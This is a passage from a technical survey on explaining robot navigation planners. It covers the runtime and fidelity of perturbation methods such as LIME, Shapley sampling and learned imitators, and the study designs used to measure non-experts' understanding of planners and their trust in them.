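Here $t_{\text{seg}}$ is the time to cut the map into segments, $t_{\text{prep}}$ the time to prepare one altered map and collect its result, $t_{\text{plan}}$ the time for one planner run, and $t_{\text{fit}}$ the time to fit the linear formula.

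Halilović and Krivić measured the runtime of these parts for TEB. Runtime grew linearly with the number of altered maps. Preparing and running the planner took the most time, and most of that was the planning itself. Segmentation time stayed constant because segmentation happens only once. Even with few altered maps, LIME was too slow to explain every plan, since TEB produces a new one every 200 milliseconds.

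If TEB needs 10 milliseconds per map and the other terms are negligible, all 1,024 combinations of ten segments take about ten seconds. A robot moving at 0.8 metres per second, the top speed in *NavPatch*, travels eight metres in that time. The earlier estimate of three and a half minutes assumed 200 milliseconds per map, the longest a planner can take and still finish within its cycle. One cycle has time for 20 plans, or only 13 if preparing each map takes 3 milliseconds and segmentation and fitting together take 20 milliseconds.

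The altered maps are independent, so several processor cores can work on them at once. Eight cores would cut the ten seconds to about 1.3, provided the robot doesn't need them for driving. Using fewer segments saves much more time. Five segments have only 32 combinations, which take 0.32 seconds, and four have 16, which fit within one cycle. But the explanation becomes less detailed, because a program that treats a whole wall as one segment can't show which end of it makes the robot move aside.

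Some explanations don't have to keep up with the robot. When a chair blocks the doorway and TIAGo stops, a picture that takes ten seconds to generate can still match the room because the obstacles haven't moved. A program can also store the costmap, global plan and velocities from a puzzling moment and generate the explanation later.

### What to report

A runtime is hard to interpret without the number of planner runs the explanation needed. Laboratories can compare that number because it does not depend on the computer. Wall-clock time, the actual time elapsed, shows whether a particular robot can use the method. For live use, the spread matters as well as the average. If explanations take 190 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about 40 per cent of them miss a 200-millisecond deadline. Researchers should also report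 the hardware, the peak memory, and the delay between a plan and its explanation, measured in planning cycles.

*Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, by Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, describes a way to explain routes from a planner that finds the shortest path on a navigation mesh, a map that divides the walkable ground into polygons of easy or hard terrain. A user draws the route they expected, and the program looks for the smallest number of polygons whose terrain would have to change to make that route the shortest. The researchers timed three ways of finding these changes on ten problems. They solved each problem ten times on one laptop and counted anything over an hour as a failure.

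| Method | 4 changes needed | 14 changes needed | 37 changes needed | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search through altered maps | 0.3 s | 2,950 s | over an hour | 90 to 173 MB |
| One large optimisation | 72 s | 82 s | 84 s | 2,460 MB |
| Incremental optimisation | 0.4 s | 0.5 s | 1.6 s | 97 to 107 MB |

The search changes one polygon at a time and tries more and more combinations, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of changes. The incremental method starts by comparing the expected route with one alternative, and adds another only if it is shorter than the expected route. This doesn't reduce accuracy, since every method that finished found an explanation with equally few changes. But the incremental method is less general because it relies on equations for shortest paths on a graph. Those equations don't apply to TEB because it adjusts a band to satisfy several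 aims at once.

The search was slightly faster than the incremental method when the explanation needed only two or four changes, so a test on only easy problems would have made the search look better, even though it fails on hard ones. The problem with 37 changes had 22 equally short explanations. The incremental method took 1.6 seconds to find the first and 11.9 seconds to find them all. Stopping at the first saves time, but the user won't see that there are other equally short explanations.

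### Removing one object at a time

The simplest way to save planner runs is to remove each obstacle once. Ten obstacles then take 11 runs, including one on the real map. *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic, 2026) uses this approach for a simulated robot librarian. Its program keeps a list of nearby objects and what could change about each: a door can open, a chair can move, a person can step aside. It replans the route for each possible change and scores the change by how much it lowers the path's cost. A change that opens a route where there was none gets a fixed bonus as its score.

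Halilovic and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 generated grid maps and measured its accuracy on the 18.9 per cent of maps where at least one change was relevant. On average, 77.5 per cent of its top two suggestions were relevant. A simpler method, which ranks objects by their position relative to the direct corridor and does not replan, reached 60.6 per cent. When they added eight irrelevant objects to each map, the program's score rose to 87.7 per cent and the simpler method's fell to 56.9 per cent. The test favours replanning, because a change counts as relevant if it improves the route, which is what the program calculates.

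Changing one object at a time misses joint effects, such as the combined effect of the two chairs in the doorway. Also testing every pair of ten objects would add 45 runs, for a total of 56. At 10 milliseconds each, the runs would take about 0.56 seconds, which is too slow to repeat every cycle but fast enough when the robot has stopped.

### Sampling orders instead of trying every combination

Shapley values account for joint effects, but computing them exactly takes $2^N$ runs for $N$ units. Kim and Park instead sampled random orders of the units for their robot arm. In each order, the program starts with none of the units and adds them one by one, which takes $N+1$ runs, so $L$ orders take $L(N+1)$ runs.

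| Units | Runs with 128 random orders | Runs for every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,408 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 1,664 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 2,176 | 65,536 |
| 20 | 2,688 | 1,048,576 |
| 24 | 3,200 | 16,777,216 |

Half of Kim and Park's 30 tasks had 20 units (five phases with four types of input). For these, sampling takes about 390 times fewer runs than the complete table. For ten segments on a costmap, sampling 128 orders takes more runs than the complete table, so it makes no sense there. Even with sampling, computing the scores for all 30 tasks with four kinds of replacement takes about 310,000 simulated runs by this formula.

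Kim and Park tried budgets from 2 to 512 on their artificial games to see how many orders they needed, and repeated each budget 64 times. The error fell and the rankings improved as the budget grew. A tester could do the same on a few small costmaps before choosing a budget for larger ones.

A deterministic planner needs to run only once on the full map and once on the empty one, so a budget of 20 runs is exactly enough for two orders of ten segments, and the choice of orders matters. In the earlier map where A or B alone blocks the passage, whichever comes first in an order gets the whole 2.0 metres and the other gets nothing. Two independent random orders put the same obstacle first half the time, which leaves the other with no colour. The program can avoid this by using one random order and its reverse. A and B then get 1.0 metre each and the small box C gets 0.2, which are the exact Shapley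 values. This method gives exact values whenever obstacles interact only in pairs.

### A network that imitates LIME

Halilović and Krivić took LIME out of the live system. They used it in advance to make 360 pairs of pictures, each with a costmap and its LIME explanation. They then trained an image-generating network on 240 of the pairs and kept 60 for validation and 60 for testing.

The network uses pix2pix, a standard design for turning one picture into another. Pix2pix is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained together. The generator receives the costmap, with the robot's position and both plans drawn on it, and produces a coloured picture. The discriminator receives the costmap with either that picture or LIME's and learns to tell them apart. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator classifies its picture as LIME's and when the average pixel difference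 between the two pictures is small.

After 200 passes through the training data, the generator took an average of 0.25 seconds per picture, plus 0.36 seconds to load at the start. It needs no segmentation or planner runs, so additional obstacles don't require more replanning. Halilović and Krivić displayed its output over the map in RViz, the standard viewer for ROS, and updated it four times a second. TEB produces five plans a second, so at least one in five goes unexplained. Each picture is a quarter of a second old when it appears and half a second old when the next one replaces it. At 0.8 metres per second, the robot travels 40 centimetres in that half second.

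Halilović and Krivić, who judged the pictures only by eye, noticed some blurring and duller colours but considered the meaning intact. The 60 test pairs would have allowed a numerical comparison, such as the share of segments with the wrong colour. Even a perfect match with LIME would not show that the pictures are faithful to TEB. If $\hat w_i$ is the network's score for a segment, $w_i$ the score from LIME and $w_i^*$ the exact score from the complete table, then

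$$|\hat w_i-w_i^*|\;\le\;|\hat w_i-w_i|+|w_i-w_i^*| .$$

A comparison with LIME measures only the first term on the right. Training may average out some of LIME's random errors, because similar costmaps appear with slightly different colours, but it preserves errors that most of the pictures share. With ten altered maps per picture, LIME misses the barrier in six patches 85 per cent of the time, so a network trained on those pictures would probably learn to leave the barrier uncoloured.

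That problem can be fixed by running LIME for longer on the training pictures, since nobody is waiting for those explanations. With ten segments and 10 milliseconds per plan, LIME could test every combination of segments for all 360 pictures in about an hour, and the network would then learn from scores without sampling error.

The network's input picture shows the robot's outline and current velocities only through their effect on the plan, although TEB uses both. Better training pictures would not supply this missing information. Halilović and Krivić did not systematically test the network in very complex surroundings, and they expect that each type of robot may need its own network.

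### Explaining from inside the planner

A newer method also uses imitation but gives the imitator access to the planner's internal signals. Ye, Lv and colleagues built it in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) for a trained driving planner that generates trajectories by removing noise in steps. The method scores six driving rules instead of regions of a picture: avoiding collisions, staying in the lane, obeying the speed limit, respecting the car's physical limits, driving smoothly and making progress.

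Each rule $i$ has a cost $J_i$ that rises as the trajectory $X$ violates it. The exact score depends on how strongly the cost would respond to a small change in the trajectory,

$$g_i=\Big(\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert\nabla_X J_i\rVert_2^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $D$ is the number of values that describe the trajectory. To make the six scores comparable, the method divides each one by a scale estimated for that rule from the training data. A logarithm then dampens rare extreme values. Computing them exactly requires repeated passes backwards through the cost calculations. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a small network to estimate all six from features the planner has already computed, so the estimate comes with the trajectory and does not alter it.

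They also evaluated the imitation more thoroughly than Halilović and Krivić did. On the same planning steps, they compared its ranking of the rules, the size of its scores and its top-scoring rule with those from the exact computation. They also checked whether a high score for a rule was associated with a higher risk of the corresponding kind over the next two or eight seconds of simulated driving. They report that the estimates approximate the exact scores and consistently align with later risks. This supports using the scores as a warning signal, but it doesn't show that a high-scoring rule caused the planner to choose its path.

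The faster method gives a different and narrower explanation. A high collision score does not identify which car is too close. A car that has already planned a wide path round a parked van can also have a low collision score, even though the van is the reason for the detour, because the penalty for a rule is close to zero when the trajectory satisfies it. Removing the van and planning again would reveal its effect.

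### Region search on three driving planners

Yang and colleagues kept perturbation but tested fewer combinations by ranking groups of image regions first, then the regions within each group. EAGLE, the slower search they compared it with, considers every remaining region at every step. With 100 regions, this takes 5,050 evaluations $(100+99+\dots+1)$. With ten groups of ten, ranking the groups takes 55 evaluations and ranking the regions within them takes 550, or 605 in total. Each evaluation needs two planner runs, one with only the selected regions and one without them.

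The third method was RISE, which scores regions by hiding random parts of the images. Yang and colleagues ran all three on 1,000 samples with the planners BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, using the same regions and replacement. The results for BridgeAD are below, with the half-widths of the 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per sample |
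|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.652 ± 0.129 | 0.424 ± 0.144 | 320.0 |
| Region search in groups | 0.769 ± 0.094 | 0.210 ± 0.058 | 267.6 |
| EAGLE | 0.813 ± 0.026 | 0.151 ± 0.019 | 1,289.4 |

The grouped search took 174 to 1,270 seconds per sample across the three planners, RISE took 203 to 1,539, and EAGLE took 658 to 6,361. All three methods took 7 to 10 times as long on UniAD as on GenAD, as the cost model predicts if planner runs take up most of the time.

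Yang and colleagues describe the grouped search as much closer to EAGLE than to RISE in fidelity, which is true for BridgeAD and GenAD but only partly for UniAD. On UniAD, its deletion area nearly equals EAGLE's (0.154 against 0.153), but its insertion area of 0.776 is closer to RISE's 0.735 than to EAGLE's 0.876. The faster search can therefore lose much fidelity on one test and almost none on the other. Its small speed advantage over RISE is also less meaningful than it looks, because RISE's running time depends on how many random masks the tester chooses to use.

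The lost fidelity also affected a practical use of the maps. Yang and colleagues tried to predict from each map whether the planned trajectory would hit an obstacle, using three statistics: how concentrated the scores are overall, how spread out they are within each camera image, and how unevenly they are distributed across the six cameras. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collision case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without a collision. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

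With maps from the grouped search, the AUROC was about 0.77 for all three planners, and it stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 on scenes that Yang and colleagues had not used for fitting. With RISE maps, it was between 0.64 and 0.73. The more faithful maps gave a better warning signal, but two methods are too few to establish a general relationship.

Signals that take less computation can sometimes predict a planner's errors as well as the maps do. UniAD's trajectory error had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the combined map statistics, but 0.40 with the car's current speed, which needs no extra planner runs. However, speed was almost useless for predicting UniAD's collisions, with an AUROC of 0.51. Combining the map statistics with speed and nine other scene measurements raised the correlation with trajectory error to 0.48, so the maps added information.

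All of these tests were open-loop, and Yang and colleagues warn against treating the AUROC as proof that a planner is safe. They also say the method can't yet monitor risk in real time. Even on the fastest planner, a map takes nearly three minutes, which is too slow to warn about the next few seconds of driving. The method is better suited to finding risky scenes in recorded drives.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

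The fairest way to compare methods that run the same planner is to measure their fidelity after an equal number of planner runs. Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison did not do this, since RISE used eight times as many altered images as LIME. But a single number of runs can favour one method by accident, so it is better to try several numbers and plot fidelity against time. A method whose curve is higher throughout is the better choice for that planner and that measure of fidelity. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much time is available.

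The barrier in six patches illustrates such a comparison. Suppose the map has four other segments, any one patch alone blocks the way, and each plan takes 10 milliseconds to compute. The measure is the chance that at least part of the barrier gets a colour.

| Method | Planner runs | Time | Chance of colouring the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each segment once | 11 | 0.11 s | 0% |
| LIME with random maps | 20 | 0.20 s | 27% |
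| One random order and its reverse | 20 | 0.20 s | 100% |
| LIME with random maps | 50 | 0.50 s | 55% |
| LIME with random maps | 191 | 1.91 s | 95% |
| Every combination | 1,024 | 10.24 s | 100% |

At 20 runs, the order and its reverse do much better than LIME because they start from an empty map and so always include the moment when the passage closes. However, they credit the effect to only two of the six patches, the first to arrive in each order. Each of these gets half of the effect, although its exact Shapley value is a sixth, and the other four get nothing. A measure that compares scores patch by patch would penalise this heavily. If SLIC had kept the barrier in one piece, removing each of the resulting five segments once would have found it in six runs.

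Methods that learn in advance should be compared with others at equal time per picture rather than equal numbers of planner runs. The image-generating network uses no planner runs while the robot drives, so its competitors should get the same 0.25 seconds per picture, and the tester should separately report the computation used to make the training pictures. At 10 milliseconds per plan, 0.25 seconds allows 25 planner runs. The network would therefore have to be more faithful than an order and its reverse, which need only 20 runs.

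## How is non-expert understanding of a planner measured?

Even a fast and faithful visual explanation fails if people draw the wrong conclusion from it, as when the visitor blames the wall at the blocked doorway. Researchers can measure subjective understanding by asking people how well they understand a robot, or objective understanding by giving them a task that requires it. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamics of Mental Models* that most earlier studies of explainable AI measured only one of these, and that some treated people's ratings of their own understanding as a substitute for a test.

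### Five tasks and what they prove

| Task | Example question | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the obstacles | Which object affects the path most? | The person can read the picture, or knows what the planner depends on, depending on the answer key |
| Predict the next path | Which doorway will the robot take in this new room? | The person has learned something that carries over to other scenes |
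| Predict the path after a removal | Where will the robot go if someone takes the bin away? | The person knows what that object does to the path |
| Spot a faulty planner | Will this robot scrape a door frame? | The person can tell normal planning from a fault |
| Choose a change | What would you move to let the robot through? | The person can act on what they know |

In a standard test called forward simulation, people predict the planner's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, the output and the explanation, and say what change would lead to the correct output. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, by Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, describes both tests, along with a method from research on situation awareness in which the tester asks people questions at several points during the interaction instead of waiting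 until the end.

A misleading picture can cause a wrong prediction. With the two green chairs in the doorway, someone who reads the colours correctly will predict that removing one chair helps, but it doesn't. To separate errors caused by the picture from errors in reading it, the tester can score each answer twice, once against what the planner does on the altered map and once against what the colours imply. Answers that match the colours but not the planner suggest that the picture is unfaithful. If the answers match neither, people probably misread or ignored the colours.

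*Conversational Explanations* (2025), a study of image classifiers, shows how a fault-spotting task can reward plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful. Participants saw three classifiers that gave the same answers on five images, and had to rely on the explanations to pick the one that was most accurate on other images. The researchers had selected images on which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations, so people could succeed by choosing the classifier with the most plausible explanations.

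The tester could make a faulty copy of the TEB planner by setting the robot's width too small, and then pick the test scenes at random. People should judge sound planners as well as faulty ones, because someone who recognises 80 per cent of the faulty planners but also calls 70 per cent of the sound ones faulty is not good at telling them apart.

Choosing a change to the map is the closest task to what a bystander can do for a stuck robot. It's also easy to score, because the tester can make the change and run the planner again. Brandão and colleagues found that seven of their 29 motion-planning experts wanted explanations to include advice on what to change, for example that an object needs to be two centimetres closer for the robot to grasp it. Halilovic describes a robot that can suggest that people remove an object in its way.

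### Keeping the answer out of the picture

If a picture includes the local plan, people can answer "where will the robot go next?" by following the line. If they can see the legend, they can answer the removal question by repeating what green means. Correct answers to these questions show that people can read the picture, which is worth checking, but not that they have learned how the planner behaves.

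A better test separates learning from prediction. Wachowiak and colleagues describe a procedure in which people first watch the system or interact with it, then predict what it will do in a new situation. The tester compares people who received explanations in the first phase with people who did not. If the new scenes have no colours, people must rely on what they remember and have understood.

The new scenes also have to include some where common sense predicts the wrong choice. Suppose the planner takes the nearest free doorway in 16 of 20 scenes and a farther one in the other four, because the nearest is too narrow for it. Someone who always answers "the nearest" scores 80 per cent without knowing anything about the planner. If the explanations teach people to recognise half of the exceptions, their overall score rises to 90 per cent, while their score on the four exceptions rises from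 zero to 50 per cent. The tester should therefore report the two groups of scenes separately but mix them during the test, so that people can't succeed by always choosing the less obvious doorway.

The scene with the table and the new rubbish bin is a good test of whether people can predict what the robot will do when an object is removed. The table causes the detour, but most people would expect the robot to go straight on once the bin is gone. Another group of participants could learn from pictures made for other rooms. If they predict as well as the people who saw the right pictures, the benefit came from something other than the colours, such as looking at the rooms for longer.

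### Ranking objects in virtual reality

de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, tested whether non-experts can tell which obstacles matter to a navigating robot when a display highlights them. The 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and watched a simulated robot drive towards a goal among pieces of furniture and other objects. They were 24.6 years old on average and rated their experience with robotics at 2.8 out of 7, and with artificial intelligence at 4.1.

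The planner was a policy trained by trial and error, with rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and delays. Its inputs were the goal's position and 15 distances to surrounding objects, measured by a simulated lidar (a laser scanner). Its outputs were a forward speed and a turning rate.

To explain a decision, a program computed the derivative of the forward speed with respect to each of the 15 distances. With $g$ for these derivatives, it then removed the signs and rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1:

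$$g^{*}=\frac{|g|-\min|g|}{\max|g|-\min|g|}.$$

Each object received the highest value among the laser rays that hit it, and a white outline whose thickness showed that value.

Every participant saw all four combinations of two features, highlighted objects and visible laser rays, each turned on or off. Each combination had its own 12 scenes, 48 in total, with five obstacles per scene. Each participant saw the four conditions in a different one of the 24 possible orders, so practice and tiredness could not favour any condition. In each scene the robot drove for three seconds and stopped. The display stayed for one more second, and then participants ranked the five obstacles by their importance to the robot.

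de Heuvel and colleagues compared these rankings with a reference ranking using Kendall's $\tau$, which averages zero for random rankings. The mean was 0.52 with highlighting and 0.42 without, a statistically clear difference (F(1,23) = 15.20, p below .001). Visible laser rays made no significant difference (F(1,23) = 0.20, p = .657).

The improvement is small in practical terms. Five objects form ten pairs, so, ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.52 means that people ordered 7.6 pairs correctly on average, and 0.42 means 7.1. Highlighting therefore corrected half a pair per scene. Based on the F value, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in $\tau$ is roughly 0.05 to 0.15, or a quarter to three quarters of a pair.

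A more serious problem is that the same scores determined both the reference ranking and the thickness of the outlines. De Heuvel and colleagues acknowledge that a benefit was to be expected for this reason, but still conclude that highlighting improved people's understanding of what matters to the policy. The result supports only the claim that people can read the display to some extent. This task cannot show whether the display is right about the policy.

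Suppose the same random numbers replaced the derivatives in both the outlines and the reference ranking. People without highlighting would score about zero, because an object's position would no longer be related to its rank. People with highlighting could still read the ranks from the outlines, so the measured benefit could easily be larger than 0.10, even though the outlines would contain no information about the planner.

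De Heuvel and colleagues suggest that people scored 0.42 without highlighting because they gave higher ranks to objects that were close to the robot, were in front of it, or seemed to affect its movement. Ranking the objects by distance alone would show how much of the 0.42 such a simple rule can achieve. When asked about their strategies, participants mentioned the thickness of the outlines, but also the objects' size, the danger of a collision and how close the objects were to the robot's path. Many combined several of these, which may be one reason why the score with highlighting was far below 1. Other reasons are that the outlines sometimes differed only slightly in thickness and that hidden objects could tie at zero.

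The reference ranking can penalise a sensible answer because it only concerns forward speed. If an object makes the robot turn without slowing down, its outline may be thin, and a participant who noticed the turn and ranked that object first would lose points. The rescaling also hides how strongly the objects influence the robot overall, since the highest of the 15 values becomes 1 even if the robot would hardly react to any of them.

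The same experiment could use a reference that doesn't depend on the display. The tester could remove each object from the simulated scene, run the policy again and rank the objects by how much each removal changes the robot's speed and turning. This takes six runs per scene, one with all five objects and one with each object removed, or 288 runs of a small network for all 48 scenes. If people with highlighting still did better against this reference, that would be evidence that they learn something about the policy from the outlines.

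After each set of 12 scenes, participants answered a questionnaire, rating each item from 1 to 7. Six of the items came from the Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale, which measures how well people feel they can perceive, understand and predict what a system does with its information.

| Display | Mean SIPA score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 4.6 |
| Highlighted objects | 5.5 |
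| Laser rays | 5.5 |
| Both | 5.6 |

Highlighting (p = .030), laser rays (p = .046) and their interaction (p = .015) all had significant effects on the score. Either feature alone raised it by about 0.9, but adding the other raised it almost no further. On a single question about plausibility, laser rays made the display clearly more plausible (F(1,23) = 22.77, p < .001), while the effect of highlighting was not significant (p = .062). There were no significant effects on a single question about trust.

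The laser rays raised people's sense of understanding as much as highlighting did, but they did not improve the rankings. The rays correctly showed where the robot's sensor could detect objects, but the ranking task did not test that knowledge. People may also have overestimated what they had learned from the rays.

### Predicting what a robot dog will do next

Researchers studying explanations could borrow a prediction task from *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, a study of motion signals. For the study, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) made 78 short clips of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in four everyday situations: at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone and starting to move. In some clips the robot signalled its next action with lights, text, speech or body movements such as leaning to one side. In others it gave no signal, or two signals that matched or conflicted.

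The 210 participants each watched ten clips online. After every clip, they predicted the robot's next action from six options: turn left, turn right, go straight ahead, let the pedestrian go first, stop or stay stopped, or something else. They then rated their confidence and their trust from 1 to 7.

| Signal | Correct predictions | Mean confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 14% | about 4.7 |
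| Body movement | about 44% | about 4.2 |
| Speech | about 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | about 88% | above 5.5 |

People who saw the lights predicted correctly about 58 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the six options would be right 17 per cent of the time, so people without a signal did no better than chance, yet their confidence was above the middle of the scale. Body movement tripled accuracy but slightly lowered confidence. Researchers who measured only confidence would have concluded that the movements made the robot harder to understand.

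The design has several features worth copying. The robot follows the same basic path in all clips of a situation, so differences in accuracy come from the signals. The fixed options make answers easy to score, and the clips without a signal show how accurately people answer unaided. In explanation studies, the equivalent of a contradictory signal is a coloured map from another scene.

Part of this design doesn't suit a test of explanations. A sign that reads "TURNING LEFT" is meant to give away the robot's next move, but an explanation that did so would make the test too easy. A tester could show TIAGo's coloured maps with a first set of clips, then show new clips without the colours, stopping each one just before the robot chooses a doorway. Cohen and colleagues point out that online videos may make signals like text look more effective than they would be in person. The same may be true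 of coloured maps, which need even more attention than a short phrase.

### Time, confidence and mental effort

The share of correct answers doesn't measure how much effort they took. A bystander has a second or two to react to a robot, so a picture that people interpret correctly after 20 seconds may suit an engineer but not someone passing the robot in a corridor. Testers should record response time together with accuracy, because people can also answer faster by thinking less.

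About half of the studies reviewed in *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020) found that explanations made teams of people and robots or other embodied agents more efficient, and the other half found no difference. The review suggests that displaying and taking in an explanation may take as much time as the explanation saves. It also found evidence that explanations can make failed interactions less likely, so a tester who measures only speed could miss a reduction in errors.

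For confidence, a percentage is more useful than a rating from 1 to 7, because the tester can compare it with accuracy. If $c_k$ is a person's stated probability of being right on question $k$, and $a_k$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their overconfidence on $n$ questions is

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}(c_k-a_k).$$

Someone who is 80 per cent sure on average but gets half the answers right has an overconfidence of 0.3. It also helps to check whether people are surer of their correct answers than their wrong ones. A person who is 50 per cent sure of everything and right half the time has an overconfidence of zero, but can't tell which of their predictions to rely on.

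Researchers can measure mental effort by asking people to rate it after each task, or by having them do a simple second task at the same time, such as counting tones, on which they do worse when the main task is demanding. Effort matters especially when explanations arrive continuously. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot guide dog that speaks phrases of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". Among the versions that described both obstacles and the route, people generally rated the one that spoke every three seconds higher than the one that spoke every two. The faster version also used more camera frames, so pace alone may not explain the difference.

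### Feeling that you understand

Questionnaires are much easier to run than prediction tasks. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues is widely used. They first wrote a checklist for researchers to assess explanations themselves, then adapted it for users. According to Wachowiak and colleagues, the checklist covers whether an explanation improves understanding, is satisfying, has enough detail, is complete enough, helps with using the software, and shows how accurate and reliable the software is. Hoffman and colleagues treat satisfaction as only one stage of an evaluation. The next stage tests people's mental model, meaning how they think the system works, and after that come effects such as performance and trust.

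Young and colleagues used seven items adapted from this scale. Their 12 participants, ten of them sighted people wearing eye masks, walked behind the robot guide dog and then rated its explanations and their trust in it. The study did not test whether participants could predict the robot's next turn, so a high rating could mean that they understood the robot or just that they liked getting an explanation.

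A question about prediction can also measure how confident people feel rather than how accurately they predict. In *CoRI* (2025), a study of how a robot announces movements close to a person's body, participants rated the statement "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action."

Gebellí and colleagues measured both. For five weeks, a TIAGo robot patrolled patients' rooms in a care centre and sent alerts to the nursing staff's phones, for example when it detected a person on the floor. The 31 participating nurses and nursing assistants repeatedly answered six questions about the robot, each with five options, and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were of each answer. One question was how the robot detects a closed door, and the correct answer was that it finds no available path into the room. Staff could learn this only by pressing a button for more explanation after a closed-door alert.

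An introductory tutorial covered only some of the questions. The table shows scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for the 19 people who answered the questions both before and after the tutorial.

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in the tutorial: correct answers | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Topics in the tutorial: felt understanding | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Other topics: correct answers | 0.24 | 0.30 |
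| Other topics: felt understanding | 0.16 | 0.41 |

On the topics that the tutorial left out, felt understanding rose sharply (p < .001), while the small rise in correct answers could easily be due to chance (p = .37). Across 67 later questionnaires, staff who had spent more time logged in to the app felt surer about topics they had no chance to learn (r = 0.30) but answered fewer of those questions correctly (r = −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues attribute this to intuitive but wrong beliefs that nothing in the robot's behaviour corrected.

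Gebellí and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores directly, because a rating of 4 out of 7 is not the same as getting half the answers right. The different trends are more informative. The correlations are less certain than they would be with 67 independent answers, because each group of topics contained only a few questions and the same people filled in several questionnaires. The staff also received a tutorial and short texts instead of coloured maps. The study is still good evidence that people can feel they understand a robot better without actually understanding it better.

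Studies of other systems report similar findings. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, calls the problem "illusory confidence". The relationship between ratings and performance may also depend on the setting. Gebellí and colleagues cite two studies that used the same explainability questionnaire. Better ratings went with better objective results in one, but the relationship was negative on average in the other, a study of decision support in neurology.

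Taking a test can correct people's impression of how much they know. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), which studied recommendations for groups, therefore asked participants to rate their understanding before and after a six-question test. If the explanation were a coloured map, a large fall between the two ratings would suggest that the map had given people a false sense of understanding, which they noticed only when tested.

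### Do obstacle maps answer the questions people ask?

All of these tests assume that people want to know which obstacles affected the path. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) does not. The researchers showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing household tasks and asked them what questions they would want the robot to be able to answer. They sorted the resulting 1,893 questions into 12 categories.

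| Category | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | 21.4% | What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad? |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you do that faster? |
| Assessment of the task | 10.7% | How easy did you find closing the cupboard? |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you bump into the bed? |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? |
| How the robot decided | 5.4% | How did you decide where each toy should go? |

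An obstacle map could at best help with questions about reasons, decisions and hypothetical changes. These are the "why" and "how did you decide" categories and the what-if questions in the "potential issues" category, which together make up about 19 per cent of all questions. Most of these concern cooking or tidying, not movement. Participants also rated how important each question was to them, from 1 to 5. Questions about potential issues were rated highest, at 4.01, and why-questions second lowest, at 3.58.

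Why-questions still matter by these ratings, since no category fell below 3.5. The scenes also gave people few reasons to ask them, because most of the videos showed robots completing a task and only a small number of the written reports described failures. A robot that turns on the spot in front of a chair would probably prompt more people to ask why. The results do suggest that newcomers often want simpler facts first. People with little experience of robots devoted 23.3 per cent of their questions to details of the task and 9.8 per cent to the state of the surroundings, compared with 15.7 and 3.1 per cent among more experienced people. In a corridor, newcomers might ask where the robot is going or whether it has noticed the person in front of it, and a map of each obstacle's effect on the deviation does not answer either question.

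Among the why-questions, 28 per cent named an alternative, such as another action the robot could have taken. *Why did my robot choose this path?* addresses this kind of question. The researchers report that a short user study supported their explanations and that the explanations helped people understand the planning process. TIAGo's maps can't show a visitor why the global plan uses one doorway instead of the one the visitor expected.

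Even engineers often need reasons other than obstacles. The explanations that Brandão and colleagues collected include occupied space, which a coloured map can show, but also the robot's shape and dynamics, a shortage of computing time, chance and software bugs. Participants also wanted deeper explanations. When the researchers explained that the planner would have found the expected path with more computing time, three participants objected that the explanation should include why that path takes longer to find. Similarly, colouring a chair green shows that it affects the path, but not whether the gap beside it is too narrow for the robot to fit through or merely narrower than the robot's safety margin.

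Adding text to a picture can supply some of the missing information. In a user study that Halilovic summarises, people in most situations preferred explanations with both pictures and text to either alone, because the combination gave them the most information. This result is about preference, so it doesn't show whether text would have stopped the visitor from blaming the wall. A tester could find out by giving one group the coloured map and another the same map with the sentence "The chair is blocking the way", then asking both groups what they would move.

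## How is trust measured, and when is more trust a good result?

Researchers who study how people decide whether to let a robot drive measure three things. Stated trust is how much people say they trust a planner. Reliance is what they let it do, such as carrying out a path without checking it first. Trust calibration is how well their reliance on the planner matches its reliability. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes two failures of calibration: disuse, in which people do a task themselves although the robot would do it better, and misuse, in which they leave a task to the robot although they would do it better.

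Stated trust can change while reliance stays the same. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023) varied how humanlike a task partner was and how long people waited for it to act, from 1 to 20 seconds. Human likeness affected trust but not reliance, while longer waits lowered both. A robot that stops to explain itself may therefore lose some trust just because people have to wait.

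### What the questionnaires ask

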